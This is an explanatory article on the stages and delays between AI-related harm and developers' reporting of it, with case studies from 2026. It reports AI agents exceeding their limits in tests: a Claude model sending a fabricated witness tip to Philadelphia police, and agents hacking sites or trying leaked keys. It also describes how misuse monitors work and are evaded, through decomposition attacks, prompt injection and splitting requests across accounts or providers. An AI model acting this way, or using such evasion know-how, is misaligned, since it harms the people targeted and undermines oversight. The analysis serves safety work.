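# How long signs of harm and misuse take to reach AI developers' safety reporting

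## The stages between a harm and a report

When an AI system does harm, or a person uses one to do harm, the company that developed it seldom knows at once. People have to notice the possible harm, work out whether the case is real, and decide whom to tell. When people complain that an AI company was slow to report, they usually mean the total time these stages took. Large developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are central to the subject because they hold the records of what their systems did and employ the people who investigate. Victims, outside researchers and journalists have sometimes learned of harm before the developers did.

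Misuse is when a person uses an AI system to do harm or to break the developer's rules, for example by having a chatbot write fraudulent emails. Harm is broader and also includes damage that no one intended, such as a long conversation that leaves a distressed user worse off, and damage that a developer's own AI agents do during testing. (An agent is a system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, for example by opening web pages and filling in forms.) An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or helped to cause harm, or nearly did, though laws define the word more narrowly.

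A signal is any observation that could indicate harm or misuse, such as a user's complaint, a police enquiry, a newspaper story or a flag from a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories such as "harmless" and "possible fraud"). Some signals turn out to be false alarms, so a developer may first see a case some time before concluding that it is real.

### Internal and external reporting

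Internal safety reporting brings a case to investigators, safety teams, executives and, if it is serious enough, the board. External reporting brings it to the party that was harmed, an authority or the public. Internal reporting can be quick even when external reporting never happens. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an internal process of this kind. While training a model, the company tracks automatic flags for behaviour that departs from what it intended. It uses those flags in investigations and in deciding whether to continue training, all of which can happen without anyone outside the company being told.

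The two kinds of reporting also differ greatly in volume. In late September 2026, the news outlet Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Many of these incidents were not yet public. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), which relays the story, adds that the number comes from unnamed sources and includes failed attempts, that some of the tests were meant to provoke bad behaviour, and that most of the episodes are not known to have hurt anyone. The number is therefore not a count of hidden harms. By comparison, an Associated Press chronology of notable events from July to October, which appeared as Broadband Breakfast's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), has ten entries.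 Research on delays that relies on public cases therefore uses a very small and unrepresentative part of what the companies have on file.

### Timestamps and delays

A case can have up to six timestamps. Onset is when the harmful activity begins. The record is when the system saves a transcript or a website stores a form, leaving a trace that somebody could find. The first signal is when the developer receives the first observation pointing to the harm. Confirmation is when the developer judges that the case is real. Notification is when an authority or the affected party learns of the case from the developer, and publication is when a public account appears.

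Each of the four delays is the difference between two of these times.

| Delay | Starts at | Ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Onset | First signal that reaches the developer |
| Confirmation delay | First signal | Developer's judgement that the case is real |
| Notification delay | Confirmation | Telling an authority or the affected party |
| Publication delay | Confirmation | A public account |

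The notification and publication delays both start at confirmation, so adding them together would count the overlap twice. The scheme has no separate delay for the record because, where a developer keeps transcripts, the record exists almost as soon as the act occurs. The weeks or months before a person or program looks at it are part of the detection delay.

The order of the stages can also vary. On 28 September 2026, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, told the Canadian government about attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. According to Broadband Breakfast, Transluce could not confidently link the attempts to OpenAI, although they resembled activity it had recently attributed to the company's agents, and OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings. The affected party therefore heard from a third party 123 days after the first attempt,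 when OpenAI had not confirmed any involvement.

Containment, meaning whatever stops the harmful activity (banning an account, halting a test), follows a separate timeline. Anthropic began to review transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026 and halted all such tests the same day, once staff had seen transcripts in which Claude may have reached the internet. It acted on suspicion, a week before it published on 30 July. But the earliest incident dated back to April, months before the halt. Anthropic has since moved containment earlier. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to break out of a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, all before anyone has judged whether the case is real.

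### Why one figure misleads

Published delays for AI incidents cannot be meaningfully averaged when they measure different intervals. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives the time from onset to discovery for two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An unreleased model wrote stray instructions into its own working summaries on 18 July, and OpenAI found out 22 days later, on 9 August. On 15 May, another model tried access keys it had found in public code repositories, and OpenAI found out after ten days. For Google's case, the known interval runs from onset to publication. Its Gemini model hacked three companies in May, and the public heard on 18 September, after an enquiry by *The Wall Street Journal*. This looks far slower, but the Associated Press chronology has no date for Google's own discovery, which could have come in May or in September.

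A single total, such as 80 days, also doesn't show which stage needs to be shortened. If most of the time passes before the first signal, the developer needs to look at more of its records, or look at them sooner. If most of it passes after confirmation, the delay comes from how the company decides to tell people, which better monitoring will not fix.

A harm that nobody ever finds has an onset and perhaps a record, but no first signal, so its delay cannot be calculated. Such cases are missing from any dataset, which biases the delays that remain. Anthropic has come close to conceding that some exist. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of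 the conversations were short, but wrote that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The gap had also distorted a safety report. It was open but undetected in February, when Anthropic's first Risk Report put the risk from its models at "very low", an assessment the company has since changed to "low".

### The Philadelphia police tip

One case from the summer of 2026 is unusually well dated. Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about unsolved homicides. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model submitted a tip in the voice of a witness who recalled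 someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The witness did not exist, and the page had not described a suspect.

Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), an AFP story, gives the later dates, most of which come from the police. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and shut down the test process responsible. It told the department on 7 October, the two sides met the next day, and both went public on 9 October. Anthropic therefore discovered the tip 72 days after it was sent, told the police 9 days later, and went public 2 days after that, a total of 83 days. The publication delay defined above runs from confirmation, not from telling the police, so it was 11 days if Anthropic confirmed the case on the day it discovered the tip.

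The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident to the City" unacceptable. Most of that delay was in detecting the incident rather than reporting it. Of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police, 72 passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to report.

Yet both Anthropic and the police had records of the tip throughout, though nothing in the police record alerted the department to a problem. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that police found the submission in the site's tip records, marked as spam, after Anthropic told them about it. Officials have not explained why it went to spam. The form's name and contact fields were blank, but that would hardly have seemed odd, since the site had invited anonymous tips from the start, as WHYY's *Philly Police creates unsolved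 murder website in hopes of catching killers* reported at its launch.

Anthropic had the transcript, but its review of old test transcripts started five days after the tip and took the remaining 67 days of the detection delay to reach this one. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), a secondary account, explains that the company began with its cybersecurity tests and left scenarios it considered lower-risk, such as the random web pages, until last. That order is defensible, because the cybersecurity tests were where models had broken into real organisations. But it accounted for much of the delay, and reading the other transcripts faster would have shortened it.

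Anthropic says that this and the other cases it disclosed the same day "had minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier. From the transcript, it thinks Claude was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, though Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes the company's caution that further analysis may change this view. The police agree that the impact was small. The tip never reached their Real-Time Crime Center, and they found no sign of a breach. They credit their own safeguards for this and insist that the outcome does not make a fabricated witness any less serious. On the delay, the police have the stronger argument, because nothing Anthropic did between 18 July and 28 September limited the harm. If the email had reached a detective, the false lead could have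 stood uncorrected for the same 81 days.

The nine days are harder to judge because the public dates fit two readings. Anthropic's explanation, which Novaknown quotes, is that it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete. If so, "discovered" on 28 September may mean only that someone saw the transcript, and confirmation may have come as late as 7 October, which would make the nine days almost all confirmation delay. If Anthropic was already sure on 28 September, they were notification delay. Novaknown objects that the company was sure enough to stop the test on the day it found the tip. That is true, but halting one's own test on a suspicion takes little effort and needs little proof. A stronger objection to Anthropic's explanation is that a short provisional warning to the police would have taken little effort too.

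The public accounts do not show whether an automatic flag or a human reader produced the first signal, or when the case reached Anthropic's executives or its board, so the internal delay is unknown. Anthropic also notified outside parties on different dates. It told the police nine days after discovery. As Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the White House said that Anthropic had contacted its Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development, only on 9 October about incidents discovered in late September. That was a delay of about eleven days, or somewhat more, depending on the incident. Anthropic's report was also published on 9 October, but the police, as the affected party, told the public first. Their statement was already out when CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from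 Anthropic AI* described the report as something Anthropic still planned to release that day.

Anthropic's report covered the tip along with other kinds of unintended behaviour. Novaknown relays press accounts of 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents sent through a State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. None were processed. If those dates are right, cases that began months apart were published on the same date, and the August ones began while the Philadelphia tip was still unread. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that the company is still reviewing transcripts and will disclose further instances as it finds them.

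### The same delay over more use

Even if the detection delay stays at 72 days, the problem grows because exposure is growing. Exposure is the amount of use during which harm could occur, and it can be counted in users, conversations or hours of agent activity. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* gives one figure from the summer of 2026: over six months, OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold.

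That averages slightly more than a doubling every month. At that rate, even if the company's total computing power stayed the same, a 72-day gap that opened in August would cover more than twice as much of this activity as one that opened in July. The figure covers only one company's internal work, so it is limited evidence about customers' use. Because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, this one must have started at 1 per cent or less, and it cannot keep growing at this pace for long. Much slower growth would still matter. If use doubles in a year and the developer still takes 72 days to notice a harm, twice as much activity will take place before the first signal arrives as a year earlier.

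## How automated monitoring turns customer activity into a flag

Large AI services handle far more conversations than people could read, so a program usually has to pick out the few that need attention. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools among the ways the company learns of misuse, along with its enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public sources. How early a flag can appear depends largely on how much activity the program analyzes together, which may be one message, a whole conversation, several weeks of an account's use, or a large batch of conversations from many accounts.

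*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) includes an invented conversation that is useful for comparing these. A user gives an AI agent a series of small tasks that add up to a theft. At message 14 the agent drafts an email meant to trick people into giving up their passwords, and at message 25 it commits to sending it. The agent receives passwords, logs in with them, and at message 68 emails the stolen data to the attacker. Researchers call this a decomposition attack, because the user splits a harmful goal into requests that would each pass a filter.

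### During the conversation

The fastest monitor is a classifier that runs during the conversation. It scores the latest message or the answer the model is producing, sometimes together with earlier messages. If the score is too high, the system can refuse the request or cut the answer short. This takes seconds, so a classifier that recognised the draft at message 14 could stop the email before anyone received it.

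Some products depend heavily on this kind of check. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, which is for general use, has additional safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 is available by invitation.

However, a classifier can block an answer without leaving any record that reaches the developer's staff, and the attacker can then try again with different wording. The classifier also has little information about the user's other activity. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's safety systems evaluate each interaction separately for customers whose data it does not keep, although some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions.

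Automated checks work best on material that somebody has already identified. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images, and 2,018 came from a classifier for new material. No comparable list of fingerprints exists for a plan to steal passwords, so detecting one depends on inferring the user's purpose from the text.

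### After the conversation ends

If the developer keeps the transcript, a slower and more capable model can read all of it. The model lists suspicious conversations for people to investigate, often with a short reason for each. Reading the whole transcript makes the judgement easier, because the theft at message 68 explains the email at message 14. But the flag can appear only when the review runs, which may be minutes or weeks later.

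Even a short delay in flagging misuse can be too long to prevent the harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how criminals suspected of being affiliated with the data-theft group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A nightly review would probably have flagged this after the attackers had control, though it could still have limited what they did next.

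The developer also has to decide how much activity to review. Coverage is the share of activity that a monitor examines, and recall is the share of harmful cases in that activity that the monitor flags. A monitor with excellent recall still finds few of the harmful cases if its coverage is low. Coverage can vary widely within one company. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the sampling rates Anthropic has published for its own staff's use of its models. These range from 100 per cent of some agent activity to 0.02 per cent of miscellaneous traffic.

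Many reviews add a second filter to remove false alarms, but it can also remove real cases. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the second stage of Anthropic's internal monitoring cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also removed most of the true alarms. Customer monitoring may do better or worse, but it involves the same trade-off.

### Over many sessions

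Some misuse looks suspicious only when a monitor combines weak evidence from several sessions. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and attackers are three times as likely as other users to ask how a certain company formats its staff email addresses. One such question raises the chance that the user is an attacker to only about 3 in 10,000. If the same account sends five requests of this strength, each providing independent evidence, the odds rise by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. The chance is then about 1 in 42, which may be enough to justify a closer look.

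The drawback is that flags come later. If an attacker sends one such request a week, the fifth comes four weeks after the first, so a monitor that needs all five cannot raise a flag before then.

Looking at many requests together can also reveal that someone has taken over a customer's account. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that attackers have used a customer's compromised account or access key against that same customer, and that Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking at many requests over time. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers used a stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The owner of a stolen key may be using it normally at the same time, which makes the account's history harder to interpret.

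### Across many accounts

The monitors described so far look for kinds of harm that their designers anticipated. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain, Handa and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) describes a system that can find patterns nobody thought to look for. A Claude model first summarises each conversation in a large sample, leaving out personal details. The system groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, so that an unusual topic does not identify a person. Analysts then read the group descriptions rather than the conversations.

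In one case Clio exposed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. Each conversation looked harmless, and only the repetition across them revealed the network. Such a pattern can appear only after enough conversations have accumulated and somebody has run the analysis, so Clio is a slow way to find any particular case. When Clio was described in 2024, Anthropic did not let its results trigger enforcement automatically.

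Clio would almost certainly miss the password thief, who has one account and one conversation, because it leaves out groups below a minimum size. The minimum protects the privacy of people such as a user with a rare illness.

### Early flags

The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues records both whether and when a monitor flags a harmful conversation, so it can be used to measure delay. They took 582 harmful tasks from an existing dataset, each split into three to thirteen requests, along with 583 harmless counterparts. An AI model played the agent and simulated its tools. With further variants and a second type of attack, the benchmark has about 6,200 conversations.

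Each harmful conversation has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In the password example, a flag at message 25 earns credit, but one at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

The researchers allowed each monitor to flag at most 10 per cent of harmless conversations. Under that limit, recall is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags at any point, and interval credit is the share whose first flag falls inside the window. Four monitors that used the same underlying model scored as follows on the decomposition attacks.

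| What the monitor rates | Recall | Interval credit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, read alone | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| The purpose of all the tasks together, from the whole conversation so far | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| The agent's latest action, from the whole conversation so far | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Quotations that a model picks out of the conversation | 0.93 | 0.50 |

Most of the monitors had recall between 0.78 and 0.96, but interval credit ranged from only 0.14 to 0.50. Almost all of the difference came from flags raised before the window opened. The monitor that read the whole conversation and was asked about the conversation's purpose had much higher recall than the monitor that read one message, but half the interval credit.

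Some of those early flags came only slightly too soon, and most warnings like that would still be useful to a developer. The monitor that rated the purpose of the tasks often flagged the user message that came just before the agent first committed to harm. When the researchers accepted flags up to four messages early, the interval credit of the five monitors they compared rose by 0.14 to 0.27.

Other early flags rested on less evidence. The researchers examined a sample of 21 and found that many were raised at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one, nothing in the conversation up to that point was harmful. A developer who opened such a flag immediately would see an ordinary request and might reasonably close the case before the theft happened.

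An early flag is useful mainly if the developer keeps monitoring the account. It can justify saving the transcript, checking later messages sooner, or adding to the account's score, but it is poor grounds for a ban. It can also distort measurements of delay. If a researcher counts the earliest flag as the first signal, the case appears to have no detection delay, even if nobody understood what was happening until weeks later.

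The rarity of misuse makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a monitor flags 95 of them along with 10 per cent of the rest. It produces about 100,000 flags, of which roughly one in a thousand is correct. A flag is still informative, because a harmful conversation is between nine and ten times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one. But a developer could hardly have people read every flagged conversation, so it would have to set a much stricter threshold, and the monitor would miss more harmful conversations.

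The monitors also flagged harmful talk that led to no harmful action. When the researchers changed the ending so that the agent refused at the point where it would have committed to harm, the monitors that rated actions still flagged between 28 and 48 per cent of the conversations on most models. In a real service, staff would read some of these users' conversations even though the agent had already refused.

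The same monitor can also do well on one attack and fail on another. In a prompt injection attack, someone other than the user hides an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email. The monitor that rated the purpose of the tasks scored 0.52 at separating these attacks from harmless conversations, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The monitor that rated the agent's actions scored 0.985.

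These numbers are better evidence of how monitors behave than of how often a real one would succeed. One AI model wrote all the agent's messages, and AI models decided where the harm windows of the decomposition attacks began. A second model independently labelled 40 conversations, and the two sets of labels agreed on the exact message only 67.5 per cent of the time. The researchers also picked each monitor's best threshold using the test data, which inflates the interval credit. When they set the thresholds in advance, the credit fell by about 0.12 on average. Nobody in the benchmark was trying specifically to fool the monitor, as a determined attacker would.

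### Conversations that the developer does not keep

Every monitor except the live classifier needs stored conversations. Some business customers have contracts for zero data retention, under which the developer does not keep the prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. If the live classifier misses something in one of these conversations, the developer cannot run a better classifier over it later or look it up if the police ask about it.

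Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to its *Covered Models*, it did so because some forms of misuse become detectable only across many requests. It now keeps prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days by default, and automated systems check them for harmful content. It then deletes them unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Anthropic says it was already keeping conversations from its consumer plans, so the change mainly affected businesses.

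Thirty days is short compared with some known delays. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip that one of its test agents sent to the Philadelphia police. If a customer had caused the same harm and Anthropic had deleted the conversation after 30 days, the conversation would have been gone before anyone looked for it. A short window also helps attackers who space out their requests. Someone who sends one suspicious request a fortnight will send the fifth 56 days after the first, when the developer may already have deleted the early ones. The developer could keep a running score for the account instead, but an investigator then couldn't see what had raised it.

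There is a strong case for storing less customer data, and detecting misuse sooner does not automatically justify keeping everyone's conversations. A hospital or a law firm may send an AI model information about people who never agreed to let an AI company hold it. Stored conversations can leak, and courts can demand them. Most monitoring also falls on people who have done nothing wrong. In the million-conversation example above, 99.9 per cent of the flagged conversations are harmless. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism and treat its false alarms as an ethical question.

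Customers pressed this case with some success. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic changed course less than three months after introducing the rule, which had been a problem for companies with strict data protection and sovereignty requirements. The headline slightly overstates the change, since 30-day retention remains the default. But Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces an alternative, developed with more than 100 customers in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Under this alternative, customers store the data in cloud systems they control, and Anthropic's automated monitoring checks it there.

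OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it then sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without revealing the content. OpenAI requires customers who use it to set up storage under their own control.

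These systems could restore monitoring across many requests without giving the developer a copy of everything, but they may also slow the response to a flag. In Anthropic's version, only the customer's own staff can review a flagged conversation, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. That should work well when an outsider has stolen the customer's key, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It is less reassuring if the customer, or a senior person there, is responsible for the misuse. The Stack reports that the customer also sets its own retention policy, which limits how far back anyone can look.

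Anthropic is introducing its system in phases from autumn 2026. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2, with zero retention for internal business applications. Live classifiers still run on that traffic, but Anthropic has no stored conversations to review, a gap that the 30-day rule had closed in June.

### Access through cloud companies

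Many businesses use AI models through a cloud company, which adds another set of records and contracts between the user and the developer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers of its Bedrock service choose a setting under which it neither stores requests and answers nor shares them with the model's developer. Another setting, which customers must accept to use certain models, allows AWS to keep the data and share it with the developer. The data a developer can review may therefore depend on which setting the customer chose in AWS.

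Anthropic applies its retention rule to its most capable models wherever customers use them, including on Bedrock and the cloud services of Google and Microsoft. Its other models, which include Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, stay under the customer's existing settings. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and all but one of them used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. In the exception, somebody copied a newer model's outputs to train another model.

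That doesn't prove that Anthropic put the stricter rule on the wrong models. Fable 5 was available for less than three months of that period, and its stronger safeguards may have deterred attackers. The report also includes only misuse that Anthropic detected. Still, assessing how quickly the company notices misuse requires looking at its older and smaller models as well as its most capable ones.

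### Misuse that no single company can see

A user can defeat account scoring by spreading requests over several accounts. In the earlier example, five weak pieces of evidence raised the odds of an attack by a factor of 243. If the attacker sends each request from a different account, the odds for each account rise only by a factor of three. A developer may be able to link the accounts through payment details, internet addresses or similar wording, but it has to do so before it can combine the evidence.

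An attack is harder to detect when the attacker uses models from several companies. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* calls developers' logs the clearest and most detailed source on how attackers use AI, but points out that each provider then has only part of the record. One company might have the questions about the target while another has the code for the attack, and each could look like normal work. Developers could pass leads to one another, but according to the article, they do so only when it suits them.

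Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The developer then receives no conversations to monitor and has no account to ban. According to the article, attackers will probably move to such models if they become roughly as cost-effective as commercial services, if safeguards on those services become too restrictive, or if most attacks do not need the best models.

Restrictive safeguards make the number of flags hard to interpret. If a developer tightens its filters and flags fall, misuse may have fallen, or attackers may have moved somewhere the developer cannot see. The developer's average detection delay could also shorten if the attackers who are hardest to catch leave first.

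### Eleven months without biological-weapons filters

Most of these gaps result from contracts or attackers' choices, but Anthropic also created one by mistake. In May 2025, it began deploying models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Those classifiers did not run on any traffic through its contractor feedback platforms until April 2026, according to The Next Web's report on the company's August 2026 Risk Report.

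About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations rather than just rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic admits that many vendors could not have screened out even the lower tier of attacker it worries about, and that someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

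The cause was a single software setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and also the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, which is why the gap could last so long. If the setting had turned off only the blocking, suspicious conversations would still have reached reviewers, who might have asked why the model had answered them. With both off, the platforms produced no biological flags, just as they would have if nobody had been misusing them.

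Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 go back through every message that a person had sent during the period and look for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

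This result is fairly reassuring, and Anthropic could check only because it had kept the transcripts. Under zero retention, it would have found the faulty setting but could not have learned what people had done in the meantime. Reading flagged transcripts shows how many flags were false alarms, but it doesn't show how many harmful transcripts the model missed. A check that judges transcripts separately could also miss someone who had split a project across many of them.

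According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's argument that most conversations are short depends on the view that useful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. Short conversations do not rule out repeated interaction, since 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people average about 2,660 per person. thezvi also disputes the premise, because an attacker might be stuck on only one or two problems, in which case a single good answer could help a great deal.

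A second failure on the same platforms was briefer. In April 2026, Anthropic received an outside tip and confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The route had been open for several weeks. For about two of them, it gave access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, also without the blocking biological classifiers. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so the delay, as in the Philadelphia case, was in detection.

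The classifiers had been off on these feedback platforms for about nine months when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. The company now says the report did not consider the platforms as a source of risk. In its August report, it corrected its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The correction came about six months after the original assessment and about four months after the gap in classifier coverage had closed.

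Anthropic says it discloses failures like this partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards when the report came out.

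## From a flag to a confirmed case

Once a monitor has flagged a user, people at the developer must decide whether the case is real. In triage, they sort the flags by urgency and choose which to read. Investigators then study the conversations, look for other accounts belonging to the same person or group, and try to work out who is behind them. If they find a breach of the rules, they usually ban the accounts and may also report the case to the police. Any weeks the flag spends in a queue add to the confirmation delay.

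### Why flags wait

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe any particular company. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and 1 in 100,000 of them (12,000 people) does something in a given week that an investigator would call a real case. A monitor with 90 per cent recall flags 10,800 of them. Its false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent, so it also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users, or about 1.2 million people. Reviewers therefore receive about 1.21 million flags a week, and fewer than one in a hundred is correct.

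A reviewer who spends just under five minutes on each flag can decide 100 in a working day. At that rate, one week's flags take about 12,100 reviewer-days, and the developer would need roughly 2,420 full-time reviewers to keep up. Five minutes may be enough to dismiss a flag on someone writing a crime novel, but a real case takes longer. If each of the 10,800 real cases also needed a day of an investigator's time, the total workload would nearly double.

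The wait for a new flag is the backlog ahead of it divided by the number of flags reviewers clear in a given time. Suppose the developer has 1,000 reviewers, who together clear 500,000 flags a week. The backlog grows by about 710,000 a week and reaches roughly 2.8 million after four weeks. A flag that arrives then will wait 2.8 million ÷ 500,000, or between five and six weeks. One that arrives four weeks later will wait more than eleven weeks. If the developer then hired enough people to keep up with new flags, the backlog would stop growing, but each flag would still wait until those ahead of it had been reviewed.

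Triage changes which flags wait. If the same 1,000 reviewers always read the most urgent tenth of the flags first, they can finish a week's worth of those in little more than a day. They then have time for only about a third of the rest, and nobody ever reads the others. The average confirmation delay would look very short, because unread flags have no confirmation date and so are left out of the average.

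A second automated filter can cut the queue far more than hiring can. If it removes 99 per cent of the false flags and keeps 90 per cent of the true ones, about 21,700 flags remain, nearly half of them correct, and 44 reviewers can handle them. But the filter also discards 1,080 real cases that the monitor had caught, on top of the 1,200 that the monitor missed. Anthropic faced the same trade-off in its internal monitoring.

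### Deciding what to read first

A developer has to rank flags before anyone has investigated them, so it needs a quick indication of which are serious. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on who the user appeared to be, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage.

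Security analysts often multiply such factors together, so a zero on any one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, because multiplying would give a zero to a case where someone has clearly set out to write malware and succeeded, but has no known victim yet. That case would then wait at the bottom of the queue while the developer could still prevent the harm.

The signs that analysts usually rely on were weak guides to risk. The number of attack techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its risk score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The best marker was lateral movement, in which an attacker moves from one compromised computer to others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Part of that difference arises because the scoring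 gives a lot of weight to techniques of this kind.

Lateral movement is an awkward basis for ranking if a developer wants to act early, because the attacker is already inside the victim's network when it happens. Ranking by the number of techniques would not have singled out the group with the highest score, 100. This group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used Claude to break into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques, above the median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many and several low-risk ones used more. The group stood out because it had set up Claude to carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help.

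Guru and colleagues scored accounts that Anthropic had already caught and investigated, so their results don't show how well the score would sort a live queue full of false alarms. Anthropic says it is changing its detection systems in response to the findings.

### What an investigation has to establish

Even a correct flag may not settle whether a request is misuse. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The research aimed to find changes that would make the virus more transmissible or better at evading the immune system. Such work can help people design vaccines but can also make a pathogen more dangerous.

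Anthropic could have closed the case because the classifier had stopped every exchange, but reviewers noticed that apparently civilian researchers planned to do the work at a military institute. The company opened a wider investigation and, according to its September 2026 threat report, found a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. It banned the associated accounts before the end of the month.

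Anthropic had confirmed that the platform broke its rules. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company did not know whether the research was meant for a weapon. Reading more conversations might not have settled the question, because the users themselves may not have known what the work was for. Anthropic points to the Soviet biological weapons programme, where thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

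A developer can avoid some of this delay by acting on whichever breach is easiest to prove. In two other biology cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins that might have become either medicines or weapons. Anthropic banned their accounts for using Claude from regions it does not serve, which it could prove without determining what the researchers intended. By the date of a ban, then, a developer may not have confirmed the harm that first worried it.

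Attribution, or identifying who is behind an account, takes longer but can make a ban more effective. Anthropic says the Chinese technology company Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into its own models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to trace such accounts to an organisation rather than ban them one at a time, but the misuse may continue while investigators do this.

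Identifying the person behind an account can also fail to keep them out. The operator of the chikungunya platform had access again within days of the ban. In Bangladesh, one person who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system that Anthropic believes was for the state intelligence service. The finished system ran on other AI models on local computers, so it kept working after the ban. A developer can therefore have a clear date for when it contained a case on its own service while the harm continues elsewhere.

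### Ten days on an espionage campaign

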